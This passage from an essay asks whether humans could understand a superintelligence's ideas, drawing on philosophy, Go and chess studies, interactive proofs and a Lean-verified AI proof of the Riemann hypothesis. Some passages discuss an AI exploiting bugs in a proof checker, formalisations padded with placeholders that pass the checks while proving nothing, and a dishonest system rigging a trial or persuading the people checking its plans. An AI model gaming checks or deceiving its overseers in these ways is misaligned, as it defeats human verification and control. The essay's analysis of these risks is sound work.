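People may fail to understand an idea because nobody has taught it to them, because it is too long to hold in mind, or because a human mind cannot form it at all. Teaching is enough in the first case, as it would have been for the medieval observer.

Length is a more serious obstacle, since people can keep only a handful of separate items in mind at once. They cope by writing things down, dividing the work and inventing better concepts. Better concepts can make an idea shorter, so a later generation may understand one that was too long for an earlier generation. Multiplying 347 by 86 is hard in Roman numerals, but a child who knows the decimal system can do it easily. Similarly, a chess master remembers a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, while a beginner has to remember every piece separately.

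Some things may have no short explanation. Computers have solved every chess ending with up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate. In one of them, a king, queen and pawn against a king, rook, bishop and knight, the stronger side can need 549 moves to force mate. Grandmasters can play through the moves, but for long stretches they see no plan in them. There may be a concept that would make sense of the moves, or the only explanation may be an enormous list of variations. In that case nobody understands the ending in the ordinary sense, including the computer, which looks up each move in a table. So people's inability to explain what a machine does doesn't show that the machine has an idea they lack.

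The strongest version of the claim is that another mind could grasp some ideas that no human could, whatever teacher, tools and time the human had. Ideas that humans merely lack, or that are merely long, don't meet this standard.

### The case for a permanent limit

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. One of his examples is that rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they cannot form the concept of a prime number.

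Chomsky argued that the limits on human understanding come from the same inborn tendencies that give people their abilities. Children learn their first language quickly and from rather little evidence, which suggests that they have an inborn tendency to consider only certain grammars. The same tendency would keep them from picking up a language with a sufficiently different grammar. If scientists also depend on inborn tendencies when they think up theories, some true theories may never occur to them.

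The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought almost any account of how the mind works implies it, because a mind with a definite structure suits some thoughts better than others.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more precise in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. His example is the property of the brain that produces consciousness. McGinn thinks this property is perfectly natural, and that a different kind of mind might easily understand it. But we know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through our senses, and he argues that no concept we could form from either source would connect the two.

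All three arguments draw on a comparison with other animals. Every other species seems unable to grasp some ideas that humans can. No amount of teaching would make a chimpanzee understand an air conditioner, for example. Human brains also evolved to help humans survive, so it would be surprising if they could grasp everything.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, whereas McGinn understands his own question very well. Nobody has yet shown that humans can fully understand a question and still be unable ever to grasp its answer. This does not rule out permanent limits, because if there are questions that humans cannot even ask, nobody could give an example of one.

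Chomsky's argument about grammar also leaves open the possibility that people can sometimes overcome the limits of one mental faculty by using others. For example, adults learn formal logic and programming languages, whose grammars are unlike that of any natural language, through slow, deliberate study.

### Universal explainers

Turing observed in 1948 that a person with paper, a pencil and an eraser can follow any program. With enough time and paper, that person could compute anything a more advanced computer can, though more slowly. This is a reason to think that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind.

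The ability to compute has a threshold, and all machines above it can compute the same things. The threshold is low enough that even the cellular automaton rule 110 is above it, so it is no great coincidence if evolution carried people over a threshold like this one. Chimpanzees, who cannot follow a long list of written instructions, have not crossed it, which weakens the inference from their limits to ours.

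Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* that the ability to explain has a threshold, and that people have crossed it and become "universal explainers". If a machine understands something we don't, and the only obstacle is our speed or memory, computers and notebooks can make up the difference. Deutsch argues that believing in any other obstacle means believing that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

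The second half of this argument is missing a step. McGinn thinks that humans in particular cannot explain consciousness, not that it is supernatural or that nobody could explain it. An idea could be beyond human understanding even if superintelligences routinely explained it to one another.

A supporter of Deutsch can answer that everything those other minds do is computation, and that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation. The disagreement is then over whether carrying out a computation is enough to understand what it is about.

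### Following every step

It often isn't. Many children can do long division correctly without having any idea why it works.

John Searle described a more extreme case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

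Turing's observation cannot establish Deutsch's conclusion. Searle holds that carrying out the program produces no understanding, and his critics hold that it produces understanding in the system, but on both views the man in Searle's thought experiment understands no more than he did before. A clerk who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position, and might write out a flawless explanation without being able to follow it.

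Deutsch also holds that people can keep improving their concepts without limit, by guessing and criticising their guesses. On this view, paper and pencil overcome only the limits of memory, and the rest depends on human creativity. History supports him up to a point. The human brain has hardly changed since the tenth century, yet people have come to understand curved space and infinities of different sizes, which were of no use to their ancestors on the savannah. Human understanding evidently reaches much further than survival required, but past successes don't show how much further it could go.

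The answer also depends on who counts as human. If surgeons rebuilt a chimpanzee's brain until it worked like a person's, the animal would understand air conditioners, but few people would conclude that chimpanzees can understand them. Similarly, the more a person's mind had to change before it could grasp an idea, the less this would tell us about humans as they are. Writing in a notebook changes a mind very little, while the humans with amplified intelligence who Vinge thought would understand the world after the singularity might have changed a great deal.

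### Move 37

The philosophical arguments leave the question open, but game-playing programs that are far better than people provide some evidence. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

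On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players had long considered this a bad move so early in the game, because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side and gives only vague influence over the centre in return. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

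According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move. That figure measures how rarely people would choose the move, and does not imply that they could not understand it. Fan Hui, a professional who had himself lost to AlphaGo, called it "not a human move", then called it beautiful once he saw how it worked with the stones around it. Lee told the *New York Times* after the match that AlphaGo had made him realise he "must study Go more", which suggests he did not think the game had gone beyond his understanding.

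People may have been approaching such ideas on their own. *Hybrid social learning* describes research in which a program similar to AlphaGo's successor replayed human Go games from the last 300 years. The more recent the game, the more often the program chose the same move as the human player. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when a program of this type became available to the public.

Still, move 37 is a poor sample, because it is only one move and commentators remember it partly because it made sense afterwards. A winning move that nobody could ever explain would have been less memorable.

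### What Go professionals learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a better sample of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Each move's score was 100 minus that reduction in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52 percent chance of winning when the program's choice gave 55 percent scored 97.

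The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first new move in each game, the one that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. These new moves scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but only about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11. Players also played their first new move earlier in the game.

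If the professionals had merely memorised the machine's moves, this would say little about understanding, so Shin and colleagues tested for that:

- About 60 percent of the moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved as well.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players replied better even when an opponent had just departed from the machine's recommendations, so that a memorised sequence was no longer of use.

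These tests make it unlikely that professionals only memorised whole openings, but they are less effective at ruling out the copying of local patterns. Much of the fighting early in a game takes place in the corners, where the same pattern can appear on boards that are otherwise new. A player could memorise how the machine plays a corner and use it in thousands of different games without knowing why it works.

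The study also cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on computers and elite players, describes a natural experiment that strengthens the case that they did. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their civilian peers did.

Not everyone in Go thinks that players understand the moves they have adopted from machines. In the discussion of a LessWrong essay, *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, one participant maintains that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still imitate the machine, and that play in the decisive middle of the game is no better than before. Shin and colleagues did not study later moves, so their results can't refute this. Another participant suggests that the opening may be where the machines' ideas are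 easiest for people to learn. *Article*, a post by towforce (2026) on a computer chess forum, quotes *MIT Technology Review* as reporting that even top players do not understand all of the machines' moves. One of those players said that the program seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

The lessons have not closed the gap between humans and programs either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares players on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into a chance of winning. No human has passed 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 should expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. But the gap is not a measure of ideas that humans cannot grasp, because the program also calculates faster and never gets tired. A person may understand every idea in a game and still lose by miscounting.

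### An idea that almost nobody found alone

In Go it is hard to tell whether a player has understood an idea or copied it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler task in which people could put the idea into words. Participants made ten moves through a network of links that won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, and only one of 600 participants in groups without machines discovered this strategy. A learning program found it in less than five minutes, after practising on 1,000 networks.

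In 15 other groups, three machine players joined the first generation. Participants in each later generation could watch a player from the previous generation before playing themselves. In nine of these groups, people were still using the strategy in the fourth generation after the machines. About 30 to 50 percent of participants in each generation stated the strategy in writing. Participants faced new networks every time, so they couldn't succeed by remembering a route.

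This is a clear case of people understanding an idea that they would almost never have had themselves. But the idea is simple enough to state in one sentence, and Brinkmann and colleagues chose the task so that people could learn the answer. They accept that people may be unable to learn other machine discoveries. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but so far has not given biologists a new intuition about how proteins fold.

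### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later program from the makers of AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found that many patterns of activity in the program's network corresponded to concepts that human players use.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that humans lack. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for patterns of activity that were consistently stronger in the preferred line. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept it only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's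 games better than human ones. The first test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the second eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest.

Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts.

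| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues put the standard error of this average, which measures how much it might vary by chance, at 0.12. That looks too small, since results this varied across 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would still be unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

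The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions in between. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. And because they selected concepts that another network could learn, the grandmasters' improvement can't show that every idea in AlphaZero is teachable.

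One of the puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The grandmaster had missed this idea, but it can be explained in three sentences using familiar terms. The same player's score on the concept behind the puzzle rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

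People have followed AlphaZero's plans one at a time, but they may not yet understand the general idea, if there is one, that unites them. AlphaZero's network responds in a similar way to the puzzles for each concept, but Schut and colleagues say it is not clear exactly what the plans have in common. They describe their own explanations as attempts that may miss some of the depth.

Another study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the best chess networks do much of their processing with concepts unfamiliar to people. In the early layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level, the researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strength, accuracy was only 50 to 65 percent. These figures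 measure how easily researchers can find familiar concepts in the network, but not whether people could learn the unfamiliar ones.

### An intelligence horizon?

Games have so far given little support to the idea of a permanent limit. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to derive one from physics instead. Li, a researcher at the technology company ByteDance, calls it the intelligence horizon. The argument runs as follows:

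1. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, k_B T ln 2, where T is the temperature and k_B is a constant of nature. This is Landauer's principle.
2. A mind that runs on power P can therefore process only a limited amount of information in a time Δt.
3. It can grasp a change in the world as a single meaningful step only if the complexity of that step is no greater than B ≈ P Δt / (k_B T ln 2).
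4. A superintelligence would use far more power than a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, so its B would be far larger.
5. Some steps that it understood directly would therefore be too complex for humans, who could check that they worked without ever knowing why.

Landauer's principle is sound physics, but the limit it sets is too high to matter. At body temperature, 20 watts allows about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A book of a million characters takes up about eight million bits, so a brain at this limit could take in more than 800 trillion books a second. Li's own example of something beyond the human horizon is the motion of a trillion molecules. Recording the position and velocity of each one to high precision takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than a ten-millionth of what the limit allows each second. People cannot picture a trillion molecules because of how brains work, not because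 of the heat brains give off.

Li also confuses two quantities in step 3. By complexity Li means the length of the shortest program that describes a step, but Landauer's principle applies to the number of bits a process erases. A very short program can run for a century and erase a huge number of bits. B also grows with Δt, so on Li's own formula, someone who spends a day on a step instead of a second could take in one 86,400 times as complex.

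Even a much tighter limit on single steps would not prevent understanding, because people can build up a complicated idea from simple ones. Li himself argues elsewhere in the paper that language lets a mind with a limited B represent "arbitrarily complex global structures" by combining small parts. His horizon therefore depends on the assumption that some of a superintelligence's strategies cannot be broken into parts that humans can follow. His main evidence is move 37, whose reasons he calls "physically inaccessible" to people. It is a poor example, because professionals learned to play better after AlphaGo, including in positions they had never seen. If a strategy did have no simpler parts, it would be like the ending that takes 549 moves, and the superintelligence might have no explanation of it either.

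Li concludes that as predictions approach the greatest possible accuracy, any given observer must find them harder to interpret. That may be true near the limit, when only fine detail is left to predict, but it is not a general rule. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' motions more accurately than the old systems of circles upon circles, and they were easier to understand.

None of this rules out a horizon. Li is also right that checking that something works is often far easier than seeing why. Anyone can confirm that AlphaGo won the game, and a person in the tenth century could have felt the cold air. People already depend on this difference in mathematics, where AI systems produced proofs in 2026 that are far too long for a person to read.

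## Checking a result without understanding it

A person who cannot understand an idea may still be able to check whether it is right. If you add up the odd numbers starting from 1, the total is a perfect square wherever you stop. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Someone had to find a proof of this, but checking it takes only school algebra. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A pupil may agree with every step and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A drawing can show the connection, because you turn a square of n² dots into the next larger square by adding n dots along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner. A computer can check the algebra without this explanation.

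Finding, following, explaining and checking a result are therefore separate achievements. The claim that humans could not understand a superintelligence's ideas is about following and explaining them. Even if it is true, people could still use the ideas they could check.

### A weak checker and a far stronger prover

Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or two, however clever or dishonest the solver is. Some claims are harder to check. In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs are the same if renaming the dots of one makes its lines match the other's. Someone who wants to convince you that two graphs are the same can show you the renaming. If they want to convince you that the graphs differ, they may have nothing comparable to show you. Trying every renaming would take about 3 × 10⁶⁴ comparisons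 for graphs with 50 dots.

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to test the claim that two graphs differ by questioning whoever makes it, the prover:

1. You secretly toss a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. You shuffle the names of its dots at random and show the prover the result.
3. The prover has to tell you which graph you started from.
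4. You do this 20 times, with a new toss and a new shuffle each time, and accept the claim only if every answer is right.

If the graphs differ, a capable enough prover will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one you chose, so even an infinitely intelligent prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Ten more rounds would reduce it to about one in a billion.

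Afterwards you know that the graphs differ, but not how they differ or how the prover could tell. The method depends on your coin tosses staying secret, which you could not assume if the prover were a superintelligence connected to your computers.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that two classes of yes-or-no problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. A problem is in IP if, through such questioning, an all-powerful prover can convince a checker of every true answer but has almost no chance of convincing the checker of a false one. The checker can use random numbers but has limited time. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with limited memory, however long it takes. "Limited" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE includes working out who can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. A prover could therefore convince you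 that one player can force a win, even if you could never learn how to do it yourself.

The method turns the question into a claim about a sum with too many terms for you to add up. Suppose g is a polynomial in 100 variables, with no variable raised above the third power. A prover claims that the values of g add up to S over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. You ask the prover for a formula h(x) that gives the total when the first variable is x and the others still run over 0 and 1. You check that h(0) + h(1) = S. Then you pick a random number r, fix the first variable at r, and ask the prover to justify the new total h(r) in the same way, using the second variable.

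If S is wrong, any h that passes your check must be wrong too. Two different cubic formulas agree at no more than three points, so h(r) will almost certainly be wrong as well, and the prover has to keep lying. After 100 rounds, every variable has a fixed value and you can calculate g yourself. If you choose each random number from a trillion possibilities, a false claim has at most a 300 in a trillion chance of surviving. Shamir's proof needs further steps but relies on the same idea.

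The protection against false claims holds however capable the prover is. The guarantee for true claims is less useful because it assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. A superintelligence would be a physical machine, and for many problems in PSPACE it might lack the computing power to answer the checker's questions. The checker also needs an exactly stated problem.

### What a check in Lean establishes

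Mathematicians usually use a simpler arrangement, in which the prover supplies the whole argument at once as a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that each line follows by an allowed rule. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, among the results with formal proofs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of checking, because the computer only has to check a finished proof, not discover whether the statement is true.

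The computer's check depends on a small program, Lean's kernel, which every proof must pass. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had not seen one try this unless somebody told it to. Still, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, since independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote one, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

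None of these programs can check whether the statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard shows a line of Lean code that looks just like this, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A different mistake could make the formal version of a hard conjecture trivially true, and the kernel would accept the proof.

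A person therefore has to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper it came with.

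An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can also leave gaps. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an attempt to formalise an AI result about distances between points. Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, so the system used placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. A second team completed the formalisation only by assuming the two deepest results.

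### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers and equals zero at infinitely many points of a plane. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these points, apart from one well-understood series, lie on a single vertical line. If they do, the primes never stray too far from their expected pattern, as Yates (2026) puts it in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

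On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

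The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they answered four questions that Buzzard had posed nine days earlier:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted carefully.
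- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- Does it exploit a bug? Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did several independent checkers, including con-leche.

A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

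This made the theorem certain without explaining it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge did not know why either, although he had proposed the general approach. Claude outpaced him towards the end, and he announced the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it.

### What mathematicians have understood since

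Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems and that six checkers accepted it. At ten seconds a line, someone could read the compact edition in less than a month, though not necessarily understand it.

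Mathematicians soon worked out the general route. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. A long piece of number theory sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. The limit holds throughout certain stretches of the number line, from Y to Y³ᐟ², with Y as large as you like.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the vertical line, the sum would eventually break that limit. So there are no zeros there.
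3. The zeta function is symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The last two parts use methods that experts know well, but the first part is difficult. It uses chains of about √x theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. When x is around a trillion, a chain has about a million lifts.

Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems. The version of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from the limit on the sum, and that limit from 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett also mentions a later 45-page outline of the shorter proof, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that states which steps it still takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre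 on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof. Thorne is a leading expert on automorphic forms and Galois representations, two of the subjects that its hardest part depends on. So people had an outline of the proof within two weeks, but the published guides still left important steps in the hardest part to the computer.

An AI system can help to write these guides, but Lean does not check them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study of an earlier OpenAI result about fluid flow. In that study, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not match the written proof published with it. A correct theorem can therefore come with a wrong explanation, and someone who wants to understand the theorem has to check the explanation separately.

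### The human proof announced the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) describes it as "all human, with no AI". Another Stanford mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been studying it closely for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been to spend a year polishing the proof before posting it.

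The draft ran to 940 pages. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several readers had found problems in it with help from AI models. About 90 people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The draft is therefore not a proof unless somebody can prove that step another way.

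An expert had spent months on an argument written for people to read, and it failed, while the 17 million lines that nobody had read were correct. Being able to follow most of an argument is evidence that it is right, but it can be weaker evidence than a mechanical check.

### Proofs that people could read

Other AI-assisted proofs from 2026 were much easier to absorb. One, which appeared on the same day as the Riemann proof, concerns the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with a great deal of help from AI, proved that a three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time even if no outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people can read the proof and that it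 also has a formal version in Lean.

Mathematicians improved an AI's proof about distances between points, which takes more understanding than agreeing with it. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to Park, a paper published the same day by nine mathematicians verified the argument and put it in terms others could use. The mathematicians said that human experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve it first.

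### Length, novelty or bad writing?

Tao ranks three AI-assisted proofs of 20 November by how "digested" they were. The Euler proof came first. The second, about a more realistic fluid, had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. A proof can move up this ranking, so its current position may be a poor guide to whether people will ever understand it.

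The most obvious obstacle to reading the Riemann proof was its length, much of which was unnecessary, since the compact edition is more than 220 times shorter. At 40 lines to a page, the compact edition would fill about 1,900 pages. People have written proofs that long, such as Klainerman's proof that certain black holes are stable, which fills well over 2,000 pages (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

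Novelty seems to have mattered less than many mathematicians expected. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that in March 2026 Tao thought such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. So far mathematicians have found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Zador sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 of them, and 29 percent of the links between its steps crossed between fields, both the highest figures of the five. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the proof is hard partly because few people know enough of the fields involved. A group of specialists could get round that by dividing the work.

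Bad writing is another obstacle, and the easiest to remove. Before releasing the Lean code, Alpöge had Claude produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. McBurnett reports Tao's complaint that AI systems tend to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones. In a Mastodon post about OpenAI's October papers, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who says most of them were hard to read even for experts. But AI systems can do better when asked: Claude produced a better-written version of one proof when someone requested it.

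All these proofs came from systems that had learned from human mathematics, and the proofs use concepts that at least some people already have. A superintelligence might develop its own theories for years before reporting a result. People would have to learn those theories to understand the result, and they could not judge from a Lean certificate how long that would take.

### Is an unreadable proof worth having?

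The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should not settle for such proofs. They say a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that people have their own reasons to believe the theorem and in principle need not take anyone's word for it. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas.

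De Toffoli and Duede's point about taking someone's word is the weaker part of their case. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the Riemann proof and run a checker on it, or even write a new checker. This means trusting a machine, but readers of ordinary proofs also rely on trust. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on one another's results outside their own fields, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

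Their point about ideas is much stronger. Klainerman illustrates it with polynomial equations of degree five and higher. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra.

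Still, "empty" is too harsh. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". They can now drop the condition from all of them without understanding Alpöge's proof. According to McBurnett, Axiom also extended the method within ten days to another version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although that result is so far conditional on three published theorems.

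Tao shares the concern about lost ideas. In September, Tao (2026) warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could stop a famous problem about fluids from leading to further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer would change little for them. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao urged mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing. He thinks the most valuable part is finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations, as mathematicians have long done for proofs.

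Whether 17 million lines of Lean count as a proof depends partly on how "proof" is defined. Both sides agree that the theorem is correct and that mathematicians want to know why it is true. The practical question is how much effort people will put into understanding proofs when AI systems can produce them faster than anyone can read them.

### Why plans are harder to check

Suppose a superintelligence proposes a plan to end malaria, with a formal proof that it will work. People would have to agree on a statement of what "work" means before they could rely on the proof. Mathematicians had an agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge proved it. But a plan to end malaria should not harm people, wreck ecosystems or hand power to the wrong government, and nobody has defined these conditions precisely enough for a computer. If the definitions of some groups take 5,600 lines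 that hardly anyone has checked, a definition of harm would be far longer and more controversial. A plan could meet that definition and still do something terrible that nobody had thought to exclude.

The proof would also depend on assumptions about mosquitoes, medicines and governments. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people have to find out by observation whether the assumptions are true. If the system that wrote the plan also supplied the data, they would still be trusting that system.

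Questioning the system repeatedly would not help much either. In the graph test, you can check each answer because you tossed the coin, and a wrong answer does no harm. For an untried plan, nobody has a known answer to check against. A trial on one island would give some evidence, but a dishonest system could make the trial go well and the full programme go badly.

Checking a plan can also affect the person who checks it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an inert copy of the Riemann proof, so any malicious code in the original could do nothing. A minister who reads a plan to check it has no similar protection against being persuaded by it.

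People can still check parts of a plan. Engineers can prove that a bridge design will carry a given load if the steel is as strong as its makers promise. Park recommends requiring AI systems to state, in a form that a computer can check, the claims on which important decisions depend. He admits that a valid proof may still rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or address a badly specified question. Officials could go further and reject whatever they could not check, as the cautious controller of programs does. They would lose the most by doing so in politics and economics, where people can put little of what matters in exact terms.

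All of this assumes that the superintelligence submits its plans for approval. An opponent would keep them to itself.

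## Whether a weaker side can beat a more able one

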